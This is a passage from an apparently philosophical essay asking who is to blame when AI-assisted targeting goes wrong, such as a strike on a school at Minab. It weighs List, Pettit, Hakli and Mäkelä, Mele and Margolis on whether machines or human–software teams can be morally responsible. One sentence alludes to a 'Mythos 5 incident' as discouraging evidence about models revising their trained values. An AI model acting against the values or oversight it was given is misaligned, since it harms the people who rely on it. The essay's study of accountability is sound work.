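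A responsibility gap, like the one Pettit finds in companies, would arise only if all these people had good excuses, which seems unlikely unless the reports about the warnings are wrong. But officers who can say that the machine chose the target have a convenient excuse, even if it is a bad one. To prevent this, List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or people have accepted responsibility in advance. He also supports a recorder, like those on aircraft, that would store what a system did and why. After Minab, such a record might have shown which warnings appeared on whose screen.

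### Can a team of people and software be to blame?

Another option is to blame the officers and their software as a team. The Finnish philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä rejected this idea in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who argued that it matters how people came to have their values. In Mele's example, a dean admires Ann, who works extremely hard, and has Beth, an easy-going colleague of Ann's, brainwashed to share Ann's values. Beth now works just as hard and for the same reasons, but her new values don't seem to be her own in the way Ann's are.

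In outline, the argument is this.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. It isn't autonomous if others gave it its values in a way that bypassed its own ability to assess them, and it can't get rid of them.
3. Engineers give robots their values in just this way.
4. So robots are not morally responsible, even if they can reason as well as we do.
5. People likewise set the goals of an organisation from outside, and adding robots to its members doesn't change that.
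6. So a team of people and robots isn't morally responsible either, although the people in it may be.

The best reply is that nobody chooses where their values come from. List points out that if free will required control over everything that shaped our preferences, no human would have it. He thinks we should look at what an agent can do now. An agent that meets conditions much like those Pettit sets for companies is fit to be held responsible, whoever made it.

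Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that they don't require control over everything. Ann didn't choose her upbringing, but she could question what her parents taught her as she grew up, and Beth had no such chance. List partly concedes this when he says that brainwashed people aren't fully responsible for what they do. So the disagreement is about whether training a model, or founding an organisation, is more like bringing up a child or brainwashing someone.

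The comparison with brainwashing seems too strong for organisations, because later boards can debate and change the purpose a company's founders gave it. Training a model is more like brainwashing, because it shapes the model's values before the model can assess any of them. But a model that could later examine those values, and reject some of them for good reasons, would be in a better position than Beth. Experiments are needed to find out whether any current model can do this reliably, and the Mythos 5 incident isn't encouraging.

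The reply does little to show that the team behind the Minab strike could be to blame, because others had set the team's aims and it had no procedure of its own for revising them. List would probably regard the armed forces as a better candidate for blame, since they have lawyers, rules about protecting civilians and ways of changing both. But that argument does not depend on the software, because the armed forces are a candidate as an organisation, and they were one long before they used AI.

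### Margolis's test

The version of Margolis's argument that relies on interests implies that a subagent isn't an agent, because nothing is at stake for it when it searches for a director's name. Ten subagents have no more at stake than one, so adding models doesn't add an agent. When something goes wrong, we have to look for the people who built, approved or used the system.

Although List doubts that companies are conscious, he can't rule out consciousness in future computers that resemble brains more closely. If such a computer had experiences that felt good or bad, it would have interests, and Margolis's premise that only human beings have interests would be false. But those interests would belong to the individual machine, so a team of such machines would be in the same position as a team of people.

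If having goals and acting on them is enough for agency, as List holds, the lead model is plausibly an agent already, and a well-coordinated team of models may be another. But they would be agents in roughly the way great apes are. They could act and choose, but they would not be fit to be blamed unless they could also judge right from wrong and control their actions accordingly.

Margolis and List would both look for blame for Minab among the officials and companies in the table. They would disagree only if the unpublished findings showed that everyone had taken reasonable care and the missile had still hit the school. List could then ask whether the armed forces were at fault as an organisation, while Margolis would have to call it a terrible accident. If officials did ignore repeated warnings, neither response is needed.
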